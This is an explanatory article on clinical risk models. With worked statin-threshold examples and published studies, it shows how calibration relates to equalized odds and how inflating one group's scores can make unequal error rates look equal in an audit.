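# Why equalized odds violations can be hidden by miscalibration in clinical risk prediction models

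## What do equalized odds and calibration measure in a clinical risk model?

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one within a given period. Doctors use these estimates to decide who should receive a treatment or further test. A model may work better for some patients than for others, so researchers compare its performance between groups, such as women and men or Black and white patients. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, sort fairness measures into two families. One, which includes equalized odds, compares how often the model errs in each group. The other, which includes calibration, compares how well predicted risks match outcomes in each group. Both use the same records of predictions and outcomes, but a model can satisfy one and fail the other.

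### From measurements to a treatment decision

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a convenient example because US guidelines have long tied their prescription to a calculated risk. In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's risk of a first cardiovascular event in the next ten years. The equations came from four US cohort studies with more than 24,000 participants aged 40 to 79, all free of cardiovascular disease at the start, according to the review *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*. There are separate equations by sex and race, and the other inputs are age, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, blood pressure medication, diabetes and smoking.

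Suppose a doctor enters the measurements of a 56-year-old man without diabetes, and the equations return 9%. This is his risk score, the probability of the outcome that the model assigns to him. The doctor compares it with a decision threshold, the score at or above which the model flags a patient for treatment. *Modified Treatment Approach Using Cardiovascular Disease Risk Calculator for Primary Prevention* describes the rule that came with the equations. People aged 40 to 75 without diabetes or known cardiovascular disease, and with low-density cholesterol between 70 and 189 mg/dl, should take a statin if their ten-year risk is 7.5% or more. If their risk is between 5% and 7.5%, a doctor may reasonably offer one. The man's score of 9% is above the 7.5% threshold.

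Clinicians apply this rule less strictly in practice. The *2019 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Primary Prevention of CVD* treats the score as the start of a conversation with the patient, not as the sole reason to prescribe. The 7.5% threshold also comes from earlier US guidance. A 2026 guideline replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations with a newer set called PREVENT. Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that the new guideline recommends drug treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and considers it reasonable from 3%. Treatment decisions are still based on comparing a risk score with a threshold.

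A threshold expresses a judgement about harms and benefits. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain that adopting a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. At 7.5%, the same arithmetic gives 0.925/0.075, or about twelve people who take a statin but would not have had a heart attack or stroke, for each one who would have. That ratio holds only if a score of 7.5% corresponds to a real risk of 7.5%.

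### Counting the errors

Once the outcomes are known, every patient falls into one of four cells, according to whether the model flagged the patient and whether the outcome occurred. Van Calster and colleagues give the count in each cell for 894 women assessed with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. The threshold for flagging a patient is 10%.

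| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Not flagged (score below 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Incidence is the share of a group that has, or goes on to have, the outcome. Here it is 434/894, or 49%. (Many authors speak of prevalence or the base rate.)

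The true-positive rate (TPR), which medical writers usually call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, 414/434, or 95%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of those same patients whom the model misses, 20/434, or 5%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, 164/460, or 36%. The denominator of each rate is a column total in the table.

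The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, so its denominator is a row total. Here it is 414/578, or 72%. The PPV is an average over everyone above the threshold, including women with scores of 90%, so it does not measure the risk of a woman whose score is just above the threshold.

In the statin example, a false negative is a person who goes without the drug and has a heart attack within ten years. A false positive is a person who takes a daily pill but would not have had a heart attack in that time without it.

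### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds as a general test of discrimination in prediction, with credit scores as their case study. Their definition is that the prediction must be independent of group membership once the true outcome is given. For a model that either flags a patient or does not, and for two groups A and B, this amounts to two equations:

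P(flagged | outcome, group A) = P(flagged | outcome, group B)

P(flagged | no outcome, group A) = P(flagged | no outcome, group B)

The first equation requires equal TPRs and the second requires equal FPRs. If ADNEX flagged 95% of malignant tumours in premenopausal women and 85% in postmenopausal women, it would violate equalized odds regardless of its FPRs.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds partly because they were dissatisfied with an older criterion, demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group. If a disease is more common in one group, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor, because it would flag more people in that group. Equalized odds always permits perfect prediction. It also penalises a model that predicts well only for the majority, which Hardt and colleagues hoped would push developers to collect better data on everyone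 else.

They also defined a one-sided form, equal opportunity, which keeps only the first equation. In their examples the outcome is desirable, such as repaying a loan, and people who would repay deserve an equal chance of getting a loan. In medicine the outcome is usually an illness, but the same idea applies because the patients who will fall ill are the ones who could benefit from treatment. A rule for offering statins satisfies equal opportunity if people who will have a heart attack or stroke are equally likely to be offered the drug beforehand, whichever group they belong to.

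Equalized odds can apply to the risk score as well as to the decision. If the distribution of scores for each outcome is the same in both groups, equalized odds holds at every threshold. Comparing error rates only at a 7.5% threshold tests a weaker condition, and a model that passes there might fail at 5%.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that, for example, about 10% of patients with a score of 10% have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish several levels of calibration, which differ in strictness, and two of them matter most for comparing groups.

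The crudest check is calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average score with the incidence. ADNEX's scores for the 894 women add up to roughly 353 expected malignancies, but there were 434. The ratio of observed to expected cases was therefore 1.23, which means the model understated the risk on average. The average can be right even when individual scores are wrong, because a model that scores high-risk patients too high and low-risk patients too low may still predict the correct total.

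The stricter check is the calibration curve, which plots the observed frequency of the outcome against the score. It can be drawn by sorting patients by score, dividing them into perhaps ten equal groups and plotting one point per group, or by fitting a smooth curve to the individual outcomes. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. The model underestimates risk where the curve runs above the diagonal and overestimates it where the curve runs below. The ADNEX curve lay above the diagonal almost throughout. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without, which is hard to reach for a small minority group.

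A calibration curve for the whole population can also hide opposite errors in its subgroups. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 10%, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. If 14% of the patients from A and 6% of those from B go on to have the outcome, the overall frequency is exactly 10%. The model then appears well calibrated at that score, even though it underestimates risk for A and overestimates it for B. Chakradeo and colleagues report a similar pattern in the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, a model for type 2 diabetes, which overestimated risk for non-Hispanic white people and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black people.

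Fairness researchers therefore ask for calibration within groups. In the formal version that Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) use in *On Fairness and Calibration*, the following must hold in each group and for every value p of the score:

P(outcome | score = p, group A) = p

P(outcome | score = p, group B) = p

If a risk score is not calibrated within each group, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. Pleiss and colleagues discuss this problem for risk scores in criminal courts, where a judge who knew of the miscalibration would have a reason to consider a defendant's race when reading the score. A doctor who knew that a heart-risk score was miscalibrated in this way would have a similar reason to consider a patient's group.

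### Looking back and looking forward

Equalized odds compares how often the model flagged patients with the same outcome, while calibration compares how often the outcome followed among patients with the same score. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the TPR and FPR are calculated backward from an outcome that nobody knew when the model made its prediction, whereas the PPV is calculated forward from the prediction. Calibration is also calculated forward, at each value of the score.

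The man with a score of 9% needs the forward view, since he wants to know how many people with his score go on to have a heart attack or stroke. A TPR of 95% doesn't help him, because he can't tell whether he is one of the people it describes. The backward view suits someone who reviews a decade of records to check whether the patients who had heart attacks had the same chance of getting a statin in both groups. Both views are reasonable to want, but when incidence differs between the groups, only a perfect model can be calibrated within each group and also satisfy equalized odds.

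### Same ranking, different decisions

Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients with the outcome than to patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91.

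The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would not change the AUROC, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. Halving the scores is a milder change that also preserves their order. Here are five imaginary patients from one group, with their scores before and after halving.

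| Patient | Heart attack or stroke within ten years | Original score | Halved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | No | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | Yes | 9% | 4.5% |
| 4 | No | 12% | 6% |
| 5 | Yes | 20% | 10% |

There are six ways to pair a patient who had an event with one who did not, and in five of them the patient with the event has the higher score. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, in both columns. At a threshold of 7.5%, however, the original scores flag patients 3, 4 and 5, which gives a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 33%. The halved scores flag patient 5 alone, and the TPR drops to 50% and the FPR to zero. (If the halving affected only one of two groups, the order within that group would survive, but its members would slip down the ranking of the whole population, and the AUROC for both groups together could change.)

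Real models also differ in this way. The 2019 paper compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on the records of two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 flagged 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham flagged 206. A related case is the change in the United States from the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), PREVENT gives risks about 40% to 50% lower, and a PREVENT threshold of 3% identifies about as many American adults for a possible statin as the old equations did at 5%.

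Correcting a model's scores also changes its error rates. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX to the 894 women with a method that preserves their risk ranking, both the TPR and the FPR at the 10% threshold rose.

Error rates at a fixed threshold depend partly on the scale of the scores, but an audit for equalized odds does not check that scale. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint statistics of outcome, group and prediction. When the prediction is a yes-or-no flag, the calculation does not use the scores behind it. Suppose correct scores would produce a lower TPR and a lower FPR in one group than in another, but the model overstates risk in the first group. The overstatement pushes more of that group's patients over the threshold and raises both of its rates, perhaps until they match the other group's. The auditor then finds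 no violation of equalized odds, but the rates match because the model overstates risk in the first group, whose patients are treated at a lower true risk than those in the other group.

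## Why do error rates differ between groups when every risk estimate is right?

In this example, a model gives every patient the correct ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The patients are in two groups of 1,000, H (higher incidence) and L (lower incidence). For simplicity, risk has only three levels, 15%, 5% and 2%, and no available measurement could divide the patients at each level further by risk. Doctors offer a statin to everyone whose estimated risk is 7.5% or more. The groups differ only in their risk distribution, meaning how many of their patients are at each level. The table gives the expected number of events without treatment.

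| True risk and score | Statin offered | Patients in H | Events in H | Patients in L | Events in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Yes | 400 | 60 | 100 | 15 |
| 5% | No | 400 | 20 | 300 | 15 |
| 2% | No | 200 | 4 | 600 | 12 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 84 | 1,000 | 42 |

The incidence is 8.4% in H and 4.2% in L. In H, the model flags 60 of the 84 patients who will have an event (TPR 71.4%) and 340 of the 916 who will not (FPR 37.1%). In L, it flags 15 of the 42 who will have an event (TPR 35.7%) and 85 of the 958 who will not (FPR 8.9%). The PPV is 15% in both groups.

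This is a large violation of equalized odds. People in L who are going to have a heart attack are half as likely to get a statin beforehand as those in H. Whether that is unjust is disputed, but the scores are correct, and two patients with the same risk always get the same decision. The gap arises because most heart attacks in H happen to people at 15% risk, while 27 of the 42 in L happen to the many people at 5% or 2% risk, whom the rule leaves untreated in both groups.

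### Error rates as averages over the risk distribution

The same calculation works for any calibrated score. Let f(r) be the density of patients at risk r in a group, t the decision threshold and p the incidence. Among patients at risk r, a share r will have the outcome and a share 1 − r will not. Adding up those above the threshold gives

TPR = (1/p) × ∫ r f(r) dr, taken from r = t to r = 1

FPR = (1/(1 − p)) × ∫ (1 − r) f(r) dr, taken from r = t to r = 1

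where p is itself the integral of r f(r) over all risks from 0 to 1. With only three risk levels the integrals become sums. For H, the TPR is 0.4 × 0.15 / 0.084 = 0.714, and the FPR is 0.4 × 0.85 / 0.916 = 0.371.

In these formulas, the threshold sets only the lower limit of the integrals, and everything else depends on f. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the risk distribution and the threshold together determine nearly every quantity in the fairness literature, including the PPV, TPR and FPR.

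Raising the threshold from 7.5% to 8% would affect only patients close to the margin. The TPR and FPR, however, average over the whole group, including people at 60% risk and people at 0.5%, whose treatment no sensible threshold would change. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain it with police searches of cars. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, that Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and that officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. Someone who looked only at these success rates would conclude that the police search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although the standard is the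 same. In another of their examples, officers use a threshold of 25% for one group and 30% for the other, but searches of the group with the lower threshold succeed more often (44% against 39%), so the success rates would suggest that the other group is searched on weaker evidence.

The success rate of searches corresponds to the PPV. Corbett-Davies and Goel extend the argument to the FPR and other error rates. They imagine that prosecutors start to charge many Black people with minor drug offences and courts release all of them before trial because their risk of violence is low. The FPR for Black defendants falls because the group now includes more people who would not reoffend, even though the courts have not changed their decisions about anyone else.

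A screening campaign could have the same effect on a medical model. Suppose it brings another 1,000 people from H into the records, all at 2% risk. About 20 of them will have an event and 980 will not, and none qualifies for a statin. H's FPR drops from 37.1% to 340/1,896, or 17.9%, and its TPR drops from 71.4% to 60/104, or 57.7%. The original 1,000 patients have the same scores and treatment as before.

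### Same incidence, different error rates

Two groups with the same incidence can have different error rates. If everyone in a group had a risk of 8.4%, its incidence would be the same as H's, and a model that gave everyone a score of 8.4% would be perfectly calibrated. At the 7.5% threshold, the model would flag everyone, so the TPR and FPR would both be 100%. If the threshold were raised to 9%, both would be zero.

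Such a group could even consist of the same people as H. If a model had no inputs and gave everyone in H the group's average risk, its scores would still be calibrated. The risk distribution therefore depends partly on how much information the model has about each patient.

Corbett-Davies and Goel used the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to test how losing information affects error rates. They estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence and assumed a detention threshold of 25%. The FPR was much higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, although the model ranked both groups about equally well (AUROC 0.76 for Black and 0.75 for white defendants). The researchers then pooled more and more low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave everyone in a pool the pool's average risk. As the scores moved towards the group's average of about 21%,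 fewer exceeded the threshold, and the FPR fell. It reached the white defendants' level when pooling had discarded so much information that the AUROC for Black defendants was only 0.57, barely better than chance.

Camp (2025) proved in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* that the group with the higher incidence has both the higher TPR and the higher FPR at every threshold that flags some patients but not all, provided two conditions hold. The score must carry the same risk in both groups, with higher scores meaning higher risk, and the ratio of the higher-incidence group's density to the other group's must rise with the score. In the running example, H has a third as many patients as L at 2%, four thirds as many at 5% and four times as many at 15%, so the ratio rises. Many common families of distributions meet the ratio condition, and a developer can check it on the model's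 scores.

Camp also found a minimum size for the gap. Either the ratio of the two FNRs is at least the ratio of the incidences, or the ratio of the two FPRs is at least the ratio of the shares without the outcome. H has twice the incidence of L, and L's FNR of 64.3% is 2.25 times H's 28.6%. The FPRs differ by a factor of 4.2, while the shares without the outcome differ by a factor of only 1.05, so the example meets both bounds. In a simulation of 20,000 people in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), with a calibrated score and incidences of 50% and 30%, the group with the higher incidence also had the higher FPR and the lower FNR at every common threshold.

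### The impossibility results

The link between incidence and error rates also follows from simple counting. In a group of n patients, the number of true positives is TPR × p × n. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying these and dividing by the (1 − p) × n patients without the outcome gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For H this is (84/916) × (0.85/0.15) × (60/84) = 0.371, and for L it is (42/958) × (0.85/0.15) × (15/42) = 0.089, as before. The identity holds for any rule that flags some patients in a group and not others, whether or not the risk scores are calibrated.

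In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to show that if two groups have the same PPV but different incidence, they cannot have both the same TPR and the same FPR. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a rule that produces no false positives. She applied this result to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the PPV was about equal for both groups. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so with equal PPVs, some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable.

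However, calibration does not guarantee equal PPVs. They are equal in the running example only because a single risk level lies above 7.5%. At a threshold of 5%, doctors would treat 800 patients in H, of whom 80 have an event, and 400 in L, of whom 30 do. The PPVs would be 10% and 7.5%, even though every score is correct. Chouldechova's result does not apply when PPVs differ. With suitable risk distributions, two calibrated groups with different incidence can therefore share both error rates at one particular threshold.

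*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions on a risk score, none of which depends on a threshold. The score must be calibrated within each group, its average among people with the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must its average among people without the outcome. The paper proves that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal incidence.

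The proof is short. If the scores in a group are calibrated, they add up to the number of people with the outcome. Let x be the average score of patients without an event and y the average score of patients with one. For the two groups in the example,

916x + 84y = 84 (group H)

958x + 42y = 42 (group L)

The conditions on the averages require the same x and y to solve both equations. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every patient who will have an event must have a score of 100% and everyone else 0%. If the incidences were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. The actual averages in H are 12.0% for patients with an event and 8.1% for those without, and in L they are 7.7% and 4.0%.

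Equalized odds at every threshold would give patients with the same outcome the same average score in both groups, so the theorem rules it out for any calibrated but imperfect score when incidence differs. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal incidence. Nobody can predict heart attacks ten years ahead with near-perfect accuracy.

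### Asking for less

One response is to equalize only one of the two error rates that equalized odds covers. Pleiss and colleagues showed that calibration can coexist with a single constraint on errors, such as equal average scores among people who have the outcome. Their method starts from calibrated scores and, in the group with the lower error rate, replaces the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's average risk. The scores remain calibrated, and the group's error rate rises to match the other group's.

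The drawback of this method is that some patients, chosen at random, lose their individual risk estimate. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method does better if the original scores are the best available, but they expected most practitioners to object, particularly in health care.

Sometimes even this is impossible. In the running example, patients with an event have an average score of 12.0% in H and 7.7% in L. Replacing every score in H with the group average would lower H's figure only to 8.4%, which is still above 7.7%. Equalising the average score of patients without an event fails too. That average is 8.1% in H and 4.0% in L, and replacing every score in L with the group average would raise L's figure only to 4.2%.

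### What ordinary training produces

Developers rarely impose any of these constraints. They usually train a model to minimize its average prediction error, or loss. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, studied how this affects calibration and error rates. They compared a model's loss with that of the best possible score, which uses group membership and all the model's inputs. When loss is the squared error, the average miscalibration within groups is at most four times the square root of the difference between the two losses. A model whose loss is close to that of the best possible score is therefore also close to calibrated within groups, though a small group can be further off than the average.

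The same accuracy keeps the error rates different between groups. Liu and colleagues measured the gap as the difference between the average score of people with a given outcome in one group and the average score of everyone with that outcome. For the best possible score, the gap is at least the share of the outcome's variance that the score leaves unexplained, multiplied by the average distance of the groups' incidences from the overall incidence. In the running example, the unexplained share is 0.95, and the incidences of 8.4% and 4.2% are each 2.1 percentage points from the overall 6.3%. The minimum gap is therefore 2.0 points, and the actual gap is also 2.0 points.

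More training data will not remove this kind of gap. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. As they added training examples, the difference in outcomes between people of different racial groups with the same score shrank towards zero, but the difference in average scores between people of different groups with the same outcome did not shrink.

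These results hold only if the model is flexible enough, the training data are plentiful, and the inputs reveal group membership at least approximately when membership matters for the outcome. A clinical model can violate any of these conditions, particularly if hospitals use it in a different population from the one its developers trained it on.

### Examples from medicine

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of type 2 diabetes from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, using a US health survey of 18,000 adults. Including race and ethnicity avoided the systematic errors by group that appeared without them. At a screening threshold of 1.5% for everyone, the FNR was 1.7% for white patients and less than 0.1% for Asian patients. Scores were above the threshold for 93% of Asian patients, compared with 76% of white patients.

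A much larger assessment comes from Scotland, where the health service calculates a score called SPARRA for about 80% of the population. It estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the next year, and general practitioners use it to decide whom to help in advance. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, evaluated the version in use since 2012 on the records of 4.3 million people. They found that it was well calibrated by age, sex, deprivation and place of residence. Calibration by ethnicity was harder to judge because ethnicity was missing for 11.5% of people, who tended to be older.

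The errors still differed between groups. Urban residents had a higher "false negative rate" than rural residents, and people over 65 generally had a higher one than people under 25. But Thoma and colleagues use this term for the share of people below a cutoff who go on to have an event, which is not the FNR of equalized odds. The two measures can rank groups differently. In the running example, 24 of the 600 unflagged patients in H have an event (4.0%), compared with 27 of the 900 in L (3.0%), so H does worse on their measure. Yet L has a much higher FNR, at 64.3% against 28.6%. Similarly, their "false positive rate" is one minus the PPV. The Scottish results therefore do not test equalized odds, although they do show infra-marginality in a calibrated score that doctors use. Thoma and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in risk distribution.

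They also found that accidents and other external causes were markedly over-represented among people who were admitted or died within the year despite scores below 10%, particularly for men and for people under 25. Hospital records give little warning of such events, so a score can miss them without being miscalibrated.

Where the threshold sits also matters. *Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) examined three scores on patients from Stanford's hospitals: MELD for liver disease, CHA2DS2-VASc for stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, and sPESI for blood clots in the lung. For each score, the researchers counted deaths or strokes among patients who scored too low for treatment, or low enough for early discharge, which is again an event rate among unflagged patients.

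Among patients below the usual MELD cutoff for transplant listing, 2.07% of women and 1.21% of men died, although the confidence intervals overlap. CHA2DS2-VASc ranked Hispanic patients by stroke risk more accurately than patients of any other racial or ethnic group. Yet when a 2014 guideline recommended anticoagulants from a score of 2, Hispanic patients below that threshold had the highest stroke rate, at 3.30%. A 2020 guideline raised the threshold to 3 for women and left it at 2 for men. With the same scores, the stroke rate among Hispanic patients below the new thresholds was 1.78%, the lowest of any racial or ethnic group.

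The risk distribution explains only part of these differences. Hispanic patients with a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 1 had a slightly higher risk of stroke than those with other scores, although a higher score should mean a higher risk. With sPESI, white patients with a score of 0 died considerably more often than Hispanic patients with the same score. Both scores were poorly calibrated just below the threshold, so the event rates reflect miscalibration as well as the risk distribution.

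## How can miscalibration make unequal error rates look equal?

Suppose the model still scores H correctly but overstates every risk in L by 60%. Patients in L with true risks of 2%, 5% and 15% now have scores of 3.2%, 8% and 24%. Their doctors do not know about the error and still offer a statin to everyone with a score of 7.5% or more. The 100 patients at 15% risk qualify as before and the 600 at 2% still do not, but the 300 at 5% now qualify.

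| | H, correct scores | L, correct scores | L, scores inflated by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Events among flagged patients | 60 of 84 | 15 of 42 | 30 of 42 |
| TPR | 71.4% | 35.7% | 71.4% |
| FPR | 37.1% | 8.9% | 38.6% |
| PPV | 15% | 15% | 7.5% |

The large gap between the groups has disappeared. The TPRs are identical, and the FPRs differ by 1.5 points, which chance could easily produce because the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points. The model also flags 40% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. An auditor who compared error rates using only the flags and the outcomes would pass this model.

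But a patient at 5% risk now gets a statin in L and no statin in H. The PPV in L has halved to 7.5%, which is the treatment threshold, because the 300 additional patients have a lower risk than the 100 whom the model flagged before. According to *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (2026), a model that overestimates risk flags people from groups whose observed event rate is below the threshold, and they lower the average risk of everyone treated. By the guideline's weighing of harms and benefits, treating these 400 people in L does no more good than treating none of them.

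### The implied threshold

The same thing can happen with any score. Let c(s) be the height of a group's calibration curve at score s, which is the observed risk among the group's patients with that score. If c rises with s, flagging patients with scores of at least t is the same as flagging those whose scores have an observed risk of at least c(t), so c(t) is the group's implied threshold.

In H the scores are correct, so the implied threshold is 7.5%. In L every score is 1.6 times the true risk, so c(s) = s/1.6, and the implied threshold is 7.5%/1.6, or about 4.7%. (No patient in L has a score of exactly 7.5%, so this figure assumes the same ratio holds there.) At 4.7%, doctors in L unknowingly accept about 20 unnecessary prescriptions for each necessary one, rather than the 12 that the guideline's threshold implies.

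Overestimation lowers the implied threshold and underestimation raises it. The calibration curve also gives the score that corresponds to a chosen true risk. To treat L starting at a true risk of 7.5%, doctors must set the threshold on the inflated score at 1.6 × 7.5%, or 12%. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) derive this adjusted threshold as the best one for a miscalibrated model when each kind of correct or incorrect decision has a fixed value. They also point out that if two groups have different calibration curves, a single score threshold corresponds to a different threshold on the expected benefit of treatment in each group.

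The philosopher Robert Long makes a similar point about criminal courts in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). He imagines that a COMPAS score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and that judges, unaware of this, detain everyone who scores 8 or more. The result is the same as if the scores were calibrated and the judges openly detained white defendants who scored 8 or more and Black defendants who scored 6 or more. In the running example, the equivalent would be a guideline that openly offers statins from 4.7% risk in L and from 7.5% in H.

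Long adds that if decision-makers know someone has adjusted the scores, they can interpret them differently and may make the same decisions as before. Inflation shifts the implied threshold only while doctors take the scores at face value.

### Both error rates move together

Miscalibration changes only the lower limit of the integrals for the TPR and FPR, from t to c(t). The incidence and the risk distribution stay the same. Both rates rise if c(t) is below t, because the integrals then include more patients, and fall if c(t) is above t. They stay the same if nobody in the group has a risk between c(t) and t.

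A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. L's curve starts at zero on both axes, where doctors treat nobody, and ends at 100% on both, where they treat everyone. The inflation moved L along this curve from an FPR of 8.9% and a TPR of 35.7% to an FPR of 38.6% and a TPR of 71.4%. The curve itself did not change, because the patients in L are still in the same order, and the AUROC in L is 0.70 before and after.

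Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, use the same equivalence to study corrections. They define recalibration as any transformation of the scores that never reverses the order of two patients. Every such correction produces the same decisions as some other cutpoint on the original score, so an analyst can see everything recalibration could achieve by varying the cutpoint from 0 to 1. Miscalibration that preserves the order of patients also has the same effect as moving the cutpoint.

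The two rates rise at different speeds. The slope of the ROC curve at risk r is

slope = [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − p)/p]

where p is the group's incidence. For the patients at 5% risk in L this is (0.05/0.95) × (958/42), or 1.2. Flagging them added 29.7 points to the FPR and 1.2 times as much, 35.7 points, to the TPR. For the patients at 2% risk the slope is only 0.47, so if the inflation were large enough to flag them too, most of the further increase would be in false positives.

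Groups in real data can sit at different points on similar ROC curves. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) chose one threshold for all patients so that the overall FPR was 20%. In one of their two datasets, the model detected fluid around the lungs with a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 22% in white patients, and a TPR of 79% and an FPR of 15% in Black patients. The AUROCs were close (0.89 and 0.91). They comment that most such shifts mean a model performs differently in a group, not necessarily worse.

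A joint shift in TPR and FPR is not by itself evidence of miscalibration. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) attributes such shifts to differences between groups in age and disease prevalence. The condition was rarer among the Black patients, at 16% against 27%, but the gap barely changed when Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease prevalence. The same resampling removed most of the gap for another label, "no finding".

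### Splitting a gap into two parts

If both the true risks and the implied thresholds are known, simple arithmetic separates the two causes. Write TPR(L, x) for the TPR that L would have if doctors treated everyone in L from a true risk of x upwards, and likewise for H. With a nominal threshold t, and with H correctly calibrated, the observed gap is

TPR(L, c(t)) − TPR(H, t) = [TPR(L, t) − TPR(H, t)] + [TPR(L, c(t)) − TPR(L, t)]

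The first bracket compares the groups at a common true-risk threshold, so it depends only on their risk distributions. The second bracket measures how far miscalibration has moved L along its own curve. If H were also miscalibrated, its movement would be subtracted. The same split works for the FPR.

| Gap (L minus H), in percentage points | From risk distributions | From unequal implied thresholds | Observed |
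|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | −35.7 | +35.7 | 0 |
| FPR | −28.2 | +29.7 | +1.5 |

The auditor sees only the last column. Each zero or near-zero there is the sum of two large numbers with opposite signs.

The size of the parts depends on the common threshold. At 4.7% instead of 7.5%, the TPR gap would split into −23.8 and +23.8 and the FPR gap into −40.0 and +41.5, but the totals would be the same. The nominal threshold is the natural choice because it is the risk at which the guideline recommends treatment.

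In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) propose a related method called controlled evaluation. They compare a model's performance in one group with its performance in the whole population, after weighting the population so that a chosen variable has the same distribution in both. If that variable is the risk score, any remaining difference means that the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. They warn that the method can mislead when a model fits the data poorly.

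Their simulations also show movement along the curve. When the model could use group membership, its calibration within groups improved, but its TPR and FPR did not both improve. Often one improved while the other got worse.

### A gap made by miscalibration alone

The same inflation can also create a gap where none would exist. Suppose two groups both have H's risk distribution, and the scores in one are inflated by 60%. Its 400 patients at 5% risk have scores of 8%, so doctors treat 800 people in that group and 400 in the other. The TPR is 95.2% in the inflated group and 71.4% in the other, and the FPR is 78.6% and 37.1%, respectively. The first part of the split is zero for both rates, so miscalibration accounts for the full gaps of 23.8 and 41.5 percentage points.

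The correct model produced gaps of 35.7 and 28.2 points between H and L, while the inflated model produced almost none. An auditor would be right to suspect a model with gaps that large, but can't tell from the size of a gap whether the scores are right. Correcting the scores can narrow a gap or create one.

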